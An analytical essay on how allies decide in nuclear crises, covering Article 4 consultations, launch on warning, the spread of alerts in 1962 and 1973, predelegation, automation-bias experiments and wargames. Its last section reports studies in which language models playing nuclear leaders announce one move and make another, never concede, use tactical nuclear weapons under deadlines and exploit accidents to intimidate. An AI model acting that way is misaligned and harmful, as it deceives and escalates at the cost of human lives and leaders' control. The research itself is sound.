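Lin-Greenberg also expects opaque software to weaken confidence, because ministers can't get an explanation from it as they can from an analyst. If one government believes the software's label and another doesn't, they will first have to argue about the software, and one minute won't be enough. He cites a 2018 survey in which 13% of respondents in Japan, 17% in South Korea, 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey said they trusted AI. The survey is weak evidence about crisis decisions, because it covered the general public and is eight years old. Officers have also become more willing to use such software. In 2019 the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command would not yet rely on AI to analyse drone video, and NATO has since bought Maven.

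His third concern is that an adversary could use AI to set allies against one another, for example by releasing a fake recording of a president saying that an ally isn't worth defending. The ally's government would then have to find out, in the middle of a crisis, whether the recording was genuine. In the original 12-minute example, spending two minutes on this would leave half a minute to decide.

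Lin-Greenberg describes how NATO handled an earlier cut in the time its leaders had to decide. Until 1978, analysts thought that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion of Western Europe, which would give NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. After the Warsaw Pact modernised its forces, the estimate fell to 14 days, which left four days to choose. NATO adapted by improving its communications, holding more exercises, and giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures when there was no time for political approval.

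The tension between acting quickly and consulting allies dates back to at least 1954. That year, allies adopted a resolution on political consultation, which the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported with a reservation. In a sudden emergency, he said, it was "more important to take action than to discuss the emergency", according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025).

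Lin-Greenberg offers a framework for later research. Most of his evidence is historical or hypothetical, and he doesn't measure how much AI slows or speeds allied decisions. The best reply to him is that a shared picture of events could save the time allies now spend arguing about facts and leave them more time for judgement. But CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* cautions that allies still struggle to share data, and that without the right data they could base decisions on old or irrelevant information.

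### How long real consultations take

Recent Russian incursions into allied airspace are a partial test of that reply. Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty lets any member call for consultations when it thinks a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. Members had used it nine times by late September 2025.

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Most of the times below come from Prime Minister Donald Tusk's speech to parliament the next day, as Radio Kraków's *Premier* reported it.

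| Polish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September, 22:06 | The Polish military learns that Russia has begun a massive air attack on Ukraine, and readies aircraft |
| About 23:30 | The first violation of Polish airspace |
| 10 September, about 6:30 | The last violation |
| 6:45 | Allied forces destroy the last of at least three drones |
| Morning | The North Atlantic Council meets under Article 4 |

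Poland had 84 minutes between the first report and the first violation, seven times as long as the whole flight in the 12-minute example. According to NATO, the joint military response involved Polish and Dutch fighters, an Italian radar aircraft, a NATO tanker aircraft and German Patriot batteries.

The Council met within hours of the last violation, partly by luck. The ambassadors already had their regular weekly meeting that Wednesday morning, according to SpaceWar's *Poland invokes NATO Article 4 for urgent talks after drone incursion* (2025), and they decided to hold it under Article 4. Nine days later, three armed Russian MiG-31s spent more than ten minutes in Estonian airspace. Estonia asked for Article 4 consultations, and the Council held them on 23 September, four days after the incursion.

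The Council met three days after the incursion of November 2026, with a weekend in between. Poland had planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for an extraordinary meeting, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur*, which summarises a report based on unnamed sources. The secretary general's office had reportedly urged members to use the article sparingly, for fear that frequent use would make it meaningless. If so, members also have political reasons to hesitate before consulting, and better data will not remove them.

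None of these meetings had to finish before a missile arrived. The allies keep permanent delegations in Brussels and could meet faster in an emergency, and nuclear consultation has its own procedure. The delays of one to four days are therefore some evidence of how alliances normally work, but not a lower limit on how long consultation takes. They still suggest that expecting allies to consult in three minutes is optimistic, and that one minute may only be enough to notify them.

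The open question during those days was what Russia had intended, not where the drones and missiles had flown. Allied and Polish radars had both tracked the drones in September 2025, according to the Polish government's *Airspace Violation Repelled* (2025). Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, had no doubt that the incursion was deliberate. Russia said that it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Rutte said only that the assessment was continuing. President Donald Trump took nearly half a day to comment, and his post was ambiguous, as Hubenko, Ford and colleagues (2025) recorded in *Poland calls NATO meeting after downing Russian drones*.

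The disagreement was sharper in November 2026, although Polish forces knew, partly from Ukrainian data, where the weapons had been launched, how many there were and what paths they had taken. Trump said that they had landed in Poland by accident, while Warsaw called the incident a provocation, according to UA.News' *Russian Missiles in Poland*. Tusk said that the United States did not want a response that would set off another spiral of escalation, according to the Bulgarian report *Доналд Туск след руските ракети и дрон в Полша* (2026). He said he understood that but did not always agree with how the Americans interpreted such incidents.

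Shared data therefore settled the facts, but the allies still disagreed about Russia's intentions and how to respond. This weakens the reply to Lin-Greenberg but doesn't refute it. In a nuclear false alarm, the most important question is a factual one, whether there are any missiles at all. A shared picture could save more time there than it did over Poland, provided that the allies' evidence is independent. At Przewodów in 2022, the dispute was about who had fired, and radar tracks helped to settle it overnight. But if the missiles are real and there are only one or two, the allies will again argue about intent.

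### When extra minutes help

These deadlines matter most to a government that wants to retaliate before the incoming warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. Higgins describes launch on warning as American policy, although the Pentagon has described it as an option it keeps but does not rely on.

The case for launch on warning is that a country that waits may lose much of its ability to retaliate if the attack is real. Missiles in silos can't move, and the attacker knows where they are. The attack might also kill the leaders or cut the links they would use to order a reply. The case against is that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

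Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the loss from waiting if it is, and W the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Leaving deterrence aside, launching on warning is worthwhile only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × W

In the earlier example, two independent alarms meant a 91% chance of attack, so L would have to be at least a tenth as large as W. When the two sensor chains shared 10% of their false alarms, the chance was only 9%, so L would have to be about ten times as large as W.

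L is unlikely to be that large for a country with missile submarines at sea. It might lose the missiles in its silos by waiting, but it could still retaliate. A country whose whole force is in silos, or whose command links are fragile, has more to lose. Measures that help leaders and communications survive an attack reduce L and can give a government hours to decide instead of an extra four minutes.

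The most important factor the inequality leaves out is deterrence. An opponent who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack them, so readiness to launch on warning might prevent some attacks. But submarines already provide much of this deterrence without requiring leaders to decide before incoming missiles land.

For a government that does intend to launch on warning, extra minutes help if new evidence can arrive during them. Suppose two independent alarms have sounded, and a third working sensor then reports that it has detected nothing. The chance of attack falls from 91% to about 9%. If no third sensor can report in time, the chance stays at 91% even if the leader has four more minutes to look at the same two alarms. The false alarm of November 1979 took six minutes to resolve, which would have fit within the 8.5 minutes between detection and the last possible order, but the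 alert of 6 June 1980 lasted 17 minutes.

Absorbing an attack first also gives allies time to consult about the response. Some allies may still dislike the policy. If the first missiles are aimed at bases on their territory, they would absorb the attack, and they may fear that a protector who waits will decide not to retaliate at all. A protector who launches on warning may ease that fear, but could also draw them into a nuclear war over a radar fault before they had heard about the alarm.

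## How an alert spreads through an integrated command

A government that may have only minutes to react to an attack can save time by putting its forces on alert beforehand. Crews come back from leave, aircraft get fuel and weapons, and commanders move to alternate headquarters. An opponent can see much of this activity, and in an integrated alliance other countries' forces may have to get ready too.

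### Readiness levels

The American alert scale, DEFCON (defense readiness condition), runs from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. DEFCON 3 puts nuclear-armed units on their highest peacetime alert, and at DEFCON 2 they are ready for imminent use (Burr 2003, *The October War and U.S. Policy*). Commanders can also raise the level for a single region or unit. According to Smithsonian Magazine, there have been at least a dozen regional alerts since 1959, but only four worldwide ones.

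Canada's alert scale in 1962 had two military steps, "Discreet" and "Ready", below three formal alerts that only the Cabinet could declare. At Discreet, the services reviewed their emergency plans and put ships and aircraft on short notice. At Ready, equivalent to DEFCON 3, they cancelled leave, guarded their bases more heavily and brought units up to wartime strength. *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'* (Gladman and Archambault, 2010) says that planners added these two steps because they feared a formal alert would alarm the public and increase international tension. But politicians can also miss an alert that the public doesn't notice.

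One country's alert can spread to another's forces in several ways. In a combined command such as NORAD, one commander directs units from both countries and wants them all at the same readiness. At a shared base, the host's guards and fuel crews have to prepare when the guest readies its aircraft. Officers also learn a common set of steps in joint exercises, and they can start those steps before their governments have spoken to each other.

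An alert sometimes spreads from one base to another through a wire alone. On 25 October 1962, a bear climbing a fence set off a security alarm at an American base. This caused a false alarm at another base, where crews prepared nuclear-armed interceptors for takeoff, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), slides drawing on Scott Sagan's work.

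### Alerts that feed each other

The political scientist Paul Bracken argued that linked warning and alert systems can drive each other to higher levels of alert. His *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* compares them with the mobilisation plans of 1914. In his account, interlocking alerts and plans that governments had spent a decade building pushed Europe into war, rather than any single leader or event. Once something triggered them, political leaders could no longer control them. A New York Review of Books review of his earlier book on nuclear command put the time available at two or three days in 1914 and perhaps as little as twenty minutes in the nuclear age. Bracken doubted that leaders could limit even a nuclear alert once it had begun.

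The mechanism is a loop, in which each side detects the other's precautions and responds with its own. Whether the loop dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose that n allied countries always move together, that the opponent raises its readiness by k units for each unit of allied activity it sees, and that each ally responds with r units for each unit of the opponent's. If each ally starts with a step of size s, its readiness settles at:

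a = s / (1 − nkr)

This holds only while nkr is below 1. At 1 or above, readiness keeps rising until somebody breaks the loop or both sides are fully mobilised.

With k and r both at 0.6, a country acting alone would end up at about 1.6 times its original step. Two allies that move together would each end up at about 3.6 times theirs, and with three, the alert would keep growing. This happens because the opponent sees more forces moving and responds to all of them, even though nobody has become more aggressive. The numbers are illustrative, and real leaders can decline to respond, but only if the alert cannot rise further until they decide.

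*NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) extends the argument to at least eighteen countries, nine of them nuclear-armed, whose command systems affect one another.

Alliance theorists describe a related risk, entrapment, in which a state is pulled into an ally's conflict over interests it doesn't share. Measures against entrapment often increase the fear of its opposite, abandonment, and vice versa. An ally that ties its forces closely to Washington's is harder to abandon but easier to entrap. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) describes how the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026 without notifying America's allies, and how Washington then criticised those allies for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf.

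In ordinary entrapment, a government reluctantly decides to support its ally. Integrated forces can also entrap a government by starting to move before it has decided anything.

### Canada, October 1962

Canada came close to this during the Cuban missile crisis. President John F. Kennedy warned British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan three days before he told his other allies. Canadian Prime Minister John Diefenbaker got Kennedy's message about an hour and a half before the televised announcement.

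The table combines Gladman and Archambault's account with Ghent's in *Canada, the United States, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Ghent interviewed most of the surviving ministers and several of the commanders.

| When | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October, late afternoon | Livingston Merchant, Kennedy's envoy | Showed the three ministers photographs of the missiles |
| Evening, after Kennedy's broadcast | American commanders, through military channels | Asked for Canadian units in NORAD to match DEFCON 3 |
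| Later that evening | Diefenbaker | Refused to agree until the Cabinet had met |
| That night | Harkness | Authorised the alert anyway, without announcing it or recalling men from leave |
| That night | The chief of the naval staff | Ordered the Atlantic fleet at Halifax to get ready for sea, on his own initiative |
| 23 October | The Cabinet | Met twice without reaching a decision |
| 24 October | The Cabinet | Authorised the Ready state for air force units in NORAD |
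| 25 October | The Cabinet's defence committee | Required the prime minister's consent for any future Ready state |

Historians disagree about whether Canadian forces went on alert on the night of 22 October. According to Ghent, Harkness's order met nearly all the requirements of an alert. Gladman and Archambault, who worked for Canada's defence research agency, say the chiefs of staff failed to act and lost days to needless debate. Ghent relied heavily on interviews given about twelve years later by men who had reason to present themselves as decisive. But NORAD's headquarters announced in January 1963 that Canadian units had been on alert since the beginning of the crisis, which supports their account. However, an officer's diary entry for 25 October records that NORAD's commander had repeatedly asked for higher Canadian readiness. Most likely the units made quiet preparations on the first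 night and completed the alert only later.

They also disagree about the 24 October decision. Ghent found that the Cabinet never reached one, but Gladman and Archambault cite a telegram the American ambassador sent that day after hearing of the authorisation from the Cabinet's secretary. The telegram is better evidence on this point than memories.

The navy went further than the air force. It sailed on the pretext of repeating a recent NATO exercise. The Canadian admiral in command, who also answered to a NATO commander in Norfolk, Virginia, later said that "in effect, we went to our war stations". Canadian ships tracked Soviet submarines, which let American ships move south to the blockade. *Exceptional Circumstances* (Whitby, 2022) describes cooperation between the two navies as nearly seamless. Historians can't reconstruct all of the orders because someone senior in Canada's defence leadership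 had most of the operational records destroyed.

Harkness went ahead with the alert knowing that the prime minister, Diefenbaker, had refused it, so the alert spread through a human decision rather than an automated system. Integration made that decision easier. The NORAD agreement required approval by "appropriate authorities" but did not define them for a crisis short of war. Canadian officers also talked constantly to their American counterparts, while Kennedy never contacted Diefenbaker again during the crisis. In Ghent's view, the Canadian military responded to a threat defined by the joint Canadian-American military rather than by its own government.

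The Cabinet hesitated partly because it feared entrapment. Most ministers hadn't seen the photographs and knew only what they had learned from newspapers and television. They worried that an alert might lead Washington to ask to move nuclear-armed interceptors to Canadian bases, which Moscow could see as a provocation. Diefenbaker thought Kennedy quite capable of risking nuclear war to prove himself.

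### The brake in Europe

In Europe, the alliance slowed the alert. Washington had been urging a general NATO alert, which in Britain would have meant calling up reservists. Macmillan refused on the evening of 22 October and told General Lauris Norstad, NATO's American supreme commander, that mobilisation had sometimes caused war. Norstad agreed, and by the next day he had persuaded Washington to be more reasonable. Diefenbaker then telephoned Macmillan and learned that Britain had not gone on alert, which strengthened the case in Ottawa for waiting.

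The restraint was less complete than it seemed. According to the James Martin Center's slides, British nuclear forces went on full alert on 26 and 27 October without senior American officials knowing. Macmillan wrote that he had kept to his position throughout, apart from "certain precautions" affecting the Royal Air Force. He may have been describing the same alert in milder terms.

Kennedy also worried about the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles in Italy and Turkey that local forces helped to operate while Americans kept custody of the warheads. If the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiters in return, and an officer on the spot might then fire them. On 22 October, Kennedy pressed Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, to repeat the order that nobody could fire without the president's approval. Nitze thought the existing procedures were enough but gave in. Within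 an hour, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent the NATO commander a message, quoted by History News Network, that American custodians were to destroy or disable the weapons if anybody tried to fire them without authorisation, even after a nuclear attack.

This order covered the missiles but apparently not the aircraft. According to the James Martin Center, nuclear-armed planes stood on alert in Turkey without similar oversight from senior officials. Both kinds of weapon were in Turkey under the same alliance, but a leader in a hurry had thought only of the missiles. The National Security Archive has documented that the United States removed the Jupiters after the crisis under a secret deal with Moscow and presented the removal to its allies as modernisation.

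### October 1973

Eleven years later, Washington raised its alert level before telling its allies. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and by 24 October Israeli forces had trapped an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. Just before 10 p.m. in Washington, the Soviet ambassador read Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed sending a joint Soviet-American force to Egypt and warned that Moscow might act alone if Washington refused.

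Kissinger and other senior officials met that night without President Richard Nixon, who was overwhelmed by the Watergate scandal and did not see the letter until the next day. At 11:41 p.m., the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide. When the officials learned that some East German units were on alert and that Soviet transport planes were preparing to fly to Egypt, they also alerted an airborne division and moved aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean. This was one cycle of Bracken's loop, although the Soviet moves may have had nothing to do with the American alert.

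The allies heard about the alert more than seven hours after the order. Kissinger asked the American ambassador to NATO, Donald Rumsfeld, to brief them in complete confidence, but the news soon reached the press. The alert included NORAD, and therefore Canadian forces. According to Ghent, Canada's defence minister learned of it some hours after it took effect.

On 26 October, the North Atlantic Council held two meetings that Rumsfeld called "somewhat tense". The French ambassador was the harshest critic, but others complained too. Rumsfeld reported with some sympathy that the lack of notice had made the allies feel irrelevant, and recommended doing something about it soon. Kissinger conceded to France's ambassador in Washington that "perhaps we should have told you", but added that the Europeans had behaved like hostile powers throughout the crisis.

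When Canada and the United States renegotiated the NORAD agreement in 1975, they changed the rules so that Canadian forces would not go on alert at American command.

The alert was probably unnecessary. Victor Israelyan, a former Soviet official, said nobody in the Soviet leadership had planned to intervene, and that Brezhnev had added the threat himself to pressure Washington. Kissinger had misread a pause in the Soviet airlift to Egypt as preparation for an invasion. William Quandt, a White House staff member, thought Brezhnev's letter was a bluff but said "we wanted to teach him a lesson". Kissinger later argued that he could not run the risk that the threat was real.

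Brezhnev's conciliatory reply the next day kept this unnecessary alert from escalating, but James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist quoted by Bunk, called it probably the most dangerous moment of the second half of the Cold War. The danger was that Moscow might have responded with its own alert, which American sensors would have detected while Washington was already expecting a Soviet move.

Kissinger defended the lack of consultation by citing the shock of Brezhnev's letter and the speed of events. But more than an hour and a half passed between the letter and the alert, and the reply to Moscow did not go out until 5:40 a.m. That left time for at least a telephone call to London or Ottawa, and a sceptical ally might have questioned what the pause in the airlift meant.

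### If software handles the alert

No ally has publicly described software that sets alert levels across a shared network, so these two crises are the best guide to what such software might do. Its simplest use would be to show every unit's current readiness on a shared display. In 1973 this would have cut the allies' wait from seven hours to seconds. In 1962 senior American officials could have seen that British bombers were on alert and asked why.

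The same display could hide a political refusal. If Canada's air defence squadrons had changed to "Ready" on a shared screen on the night of 22 October, an officer in Norfolk would naturally have assumed that Ottawa had agreed to the alert, although the prime minister had refused. To prevent this, the software would have to record separately who requested a step, who authorised it and what the unit has done.

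Software that recommends alert steps is more dangerous because it can increase the number of headquarters that act at once. If five headquarters use the same program and it recommends the same step to all of them, they are likely to take it together. A program that also tracks the opponent's readiness adds another problem, because a count of bombers on runways doesn't show whether some of them are there in response to the allies' own alert.

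Faster software also gives leaders less time to interrupt the loop. Four turns take a full day at six hours each, but if software cuts each turn to ten minutes, they take forty minutes, far less than the two days the Canadian Cabinet needed. A status board that lists Canada's approval as overdue would put pressure on ministers to stop deliberating, even though their deliberation slows the loop.

### Authority in advance

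Instead of trying to make political decisions faster, allies could make them in advance. In March 2026, the Atlantic Council recommended that NATO predelegate command authority, so that commanders could act under agreed conditions when there is no time for consultation. The allies would also agree on which attacks should trigger a response. The recommendation concerns AI-enabled warfare, such as attacks by drone swarms or on NATO's own software, and does not propose predelegating authority to launch nuclear weapons.

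The main argument for predelegation is that having too little time to decide could paralyse the alliance. NATO depends on national governments for some operations, especially in cyberspace, and waiting for them could let a small attack grow into a larger one. Predelegation could also reduce escalation if the allies agree on limits before a crisis instead of improvising during one. NATO already does something like this in air defence, as with the Swedish pilot who had conditional permission to shoot down an intruder over Poland.

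Gladman and Archambault would probably sympathise. They argue that the confusion of 1962 gave Canadian leaders excuses for inaction in the face of a grave threat. But their research also shows that predelegating authority doesn't save time if the people who hold it have forgotten about it. The chiefs of staff had held the authority to declare a Ready state since 1959, yet on the night they needed it, their chairman advised Harkness that the legal position was unclear.

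The stronger objection to predelegation is that waiting gives governments a chance to stop an unjustified alert. Suppose that each of five governments has a 30% chance of recognising such an alert and objecting, and that one objection is enough to pause it. If they judge independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will object, compared with 30% for a single predelegated commander who is as likely as each government to recognise the error. But the same rule also delays alerts that the alliance needs. If each government has a 10% chance of objecting to a justified alert, 41% of justified alerts will be delayed.

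That delay is too long for missile defence, which has only minutes to work. It is more reasonable when alerting nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Canada's two-day delay in 1962 did no visible military harm. The case for predelegation is therefore good for defensive fire but weak for raising nuclear readiness, yet a general rule about "time-compressed scenarios" could easily cover both.

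The allies' behaviour after both crises suggests that governments dislike predelegation once they have seen it used. In 1962, the Canadian Cabinet's defence committee moved the authority for a Ready state up to the prime minister within three days. The 1975 change to NORAD went in the same direction.

### Three centres of decision

NATO's three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, can each start a nuclear alert. An allied aircraft can use one of the American bombs in Europe only if both the American president and the ally's leader give permission, which van Hooft thinks makes the bombs less likely to be used. But this requirement doesn't prevent an alert, because an ally could load its aircraft as a precaution or at Washington's request.

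Alerts may also reach more countries than before. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026) reports that some allies have considered hosting dispersal bases, where nuclear-capable aircraft would go in a conflict so that one attack could not destroy them all. With dispersal, an alert in one country would start activity at airfields in others.

Britain has its own nuclear missiles on submarines, and only the prime minister can authorise their use. It has also rejoined NATO's nuclear mission with F-35 aircraft that can carry American bombs. Britain can therefore launch the missiles without American agreement, but would need that agreement to use the bombs.

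France is outside NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, and its president alone controls its nuclear weapons. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, France and Britain stated that their nuclear forces remain independent but can be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. According to Creedon, British representatives attended an exercise of France's strategic air forces for the first time under the agreement.

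In a speech on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger French arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence", under which allies could take part in French nuclear activities and temporarily host parts of the strategic air forces. According to Van Hooft, the policy combines nuclear forces with conventional precision weapons and involves exercises with several allies.

In 1962, Britain went on alert without Washington knowing. Better contact between Paris and London should make it harder for either to surprise the other in this way. It could also lead the two to raise their readiness together when one of them might otherwise have waited. If French nuclear-capable aircraft were at an allied base when Paris ordered an alert, the host's air defences and ground crews would have to get ready as well, whether or not its government agreed with the French assessment.

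## How AI advice affects commanders' judgement

A government can judge an ally's assessment properly only if it knows how sure the assessors were, and AI decision support can easily lose that information. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority for now. AI advice is therefore most likely to reach a nuclear decision through a conventional headquarters, as in the hypothetical case below.

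### From four vehicles to an alert

During a tense week, a satellite photographs four large vehicles leaving an opponent's garrison. A classifier gives a 70% chance that they are missile launchers. A second model estimates that launchers moving in this way are preparing to fire 60% of the time and exercising the rest of the time. Together, these estimates give a 42% chance that the opponent is preparing to fire.

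| Step | What the headquarters knows | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Four vehicles, 70% likely to be launchers | "Launchers" |
| Estimate of intent | 42% chance of preparations to fire | A red symbol, which the display uses for anything above 40% |
| Ranking | Very serious if true, but probably not true | First place on the threat list |
| Proposed option | Dispersing aircraft scored slightly better than waiting | "Recommended: disperse aircraft" |
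| Human review | One officer agreed after 30 seconds | "Approved" |
| Message to allies | All of the above | "Launch preparations detected. Aircraft dispersing." |

Most of these steps are reasonable on their own. An officer watching 200 objects can't read 200 probabilities, so the display uses colours, but it shows a 42% chance and a 99% chance in the same red. The ranking multiplies the probability of each threat by the harm it could do. A fighter patrol that is 90% likely to be hostile, with a harm score of 10, gets 9 points. The launchers, with a probability of 42% and a harm score of 100, get 42. This is a sensible way to decide what to look at first, but somebody who sees only the list may think the top item is the most likely threat.

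The allies receive two short sentences that give no probability. If an ally's software treats messages from this headquarters as 90% reliable, it will estimate the danger at 90%, more than double the original estimate, although no sensor has detected anything new.

The ally usually can't inspect the model to find out how it reached its conclusion. The company that built it may keep its workings secret, and sharing the training images may reveal what a spy satellite can see. An ally that doubts the message can say that the conclusion looks wrong, but not which step went wrong. The headquarters that sent the message may not know either, if the officers there have seen only the red symbol.

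### What an approval is worth

The officer's review is supposed to catch such mistakes. How much it adds depends on how often the officer would also have approved a wrong recommendation:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong)

Suppose that a careful officer approves 95% of recommendations when the opponent really is preparing to fire and 20% when it is not. Approval is then evidence that raises the probability of launch preparations from 42% to 77%. An officer with 30 seconds and no access to the image might also approve 90% of recommendations when the opponent is not preparing to fire. Approval would then raise the probability only to 43%, but the allies see the word "approved" in both cases.

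The numbers are illustrative, but psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure how readily people accept wrong advice from a machine.

### Experiments on automation bias

The largest such experiment in a military setting, run in 2022 and reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

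Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

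Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated changes that followed right advice from those that followed wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets training as officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university.

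In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The second pair of figures is more useful because it estimates how often a person fails to stop the machine's error.

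The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce about 524 trials. They counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly every easier round with AI advice. If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had agreed with it from the start.

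The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested helper as for one still in testing, while the comparison group made almost no distinction between the two. This is encouraging for military training, but officers can only make the distinction if they know how well tested a system is. An ally that receives "Approved" doesn't know whether the software behind it has been through years of trials or is a week-old update.

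The experiment tested cadets identifying aircraft for course credit, a very different situation from that of generals in a nuclear crisis. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer in a headquarters often sees the software's label first and may never form an independent view. The experiment could therefore understate how much AI advice affects commanders' judgement.

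People may become worse at catching software's errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program is wrong 10% of the time and officers catch half its errors, while a better one is wrong 1% of the time and officers catch a tenth. Officers would still miss far fewer errors with the better program, 9 in 1,000 cases compared with 50, but they would be a weaker safeguard because they would miss 90% of the errors it made.

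Military crews have caused fatal accidents both by relying too much on automated systems and by rejecting their correct output. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, including the two crew members of an allied British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system, according to Kahn and colleagues. Telling officers to distrust automated systems would have helped in 2003 but made matters worse in 1988.

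### Crisis games with people

Wargames put experienced players in more realistic situations, but with far fewer participants. Three wargames from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much from the systems imagined or tested in them.

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, describe a RAND game whose sides included the United States, Japan and South Korea. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, a signal an opponent could easily misread. This was a single exploratory game about machines that act rather than advise, so it can show that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended gaming more scenarios.

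CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two tabletop exercises from 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had to protect a small treaty ally from a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had some. Purple's moves followed a script that ended with conventional strikes on Green's early-warning radars and satellites.

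The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But after the large strikes, players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response. Some in the second group argued that escalating would end the crisis sooner.

The evidence is too thin to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With about 15 players in each group, a study can reliably detect only large differences, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference to nuclear risk. Both groups also faced an opponent with AI, so the games can't show what would have happened against an opponent without it. The finding about uncertainty is more interesting, because a government that doesn't know what an ally's software is doing may also want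 to act strongly to be safe.

In the third game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Lamparth and colleagues, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then played the same crisis. The game had no nuclear options. The models' responses varied with the details of the scenario and could be more aggressive than the experts'.

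None of the three studies compared leaders with an AI adviser to leaders without one, which is the comparison an alliance would need most.

### What language models recommend

If officers sometimes follow wrong advice, it matters whether that advice favours escalation or restraint. The most alarming results come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one move and make another.

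Both sides used nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games. Payne gives the same figure for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

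GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it rarely went beyond nuclear posturing and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against other models. This is worrying because warning systems and missile flight times impose deadlines on real leaders too. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

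Two of the three all-out wars came from a rule that Payne added to simulate accidents. The game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more severe one, and only that player was told it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Accidents of some size happened in 86% of games. Some models reasoned that the accident had made them look reckless, and that they could use this to frighten the opponent. A human leader in that position should want the opponent to know at once that it was a mistake.

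Newer models have since replaced all three. Playing a leader also differs from advising one who can refuse the advice. Payne's models played to win, had no voters or allies to answer to, and made moves that nobody could reject.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to an adviser's, and they were much more restrained. The researchers gave eight models 76 crises written by experts and asked which of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, a nuclear-armed state should choose. They repeated every question five times with the options in random order. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

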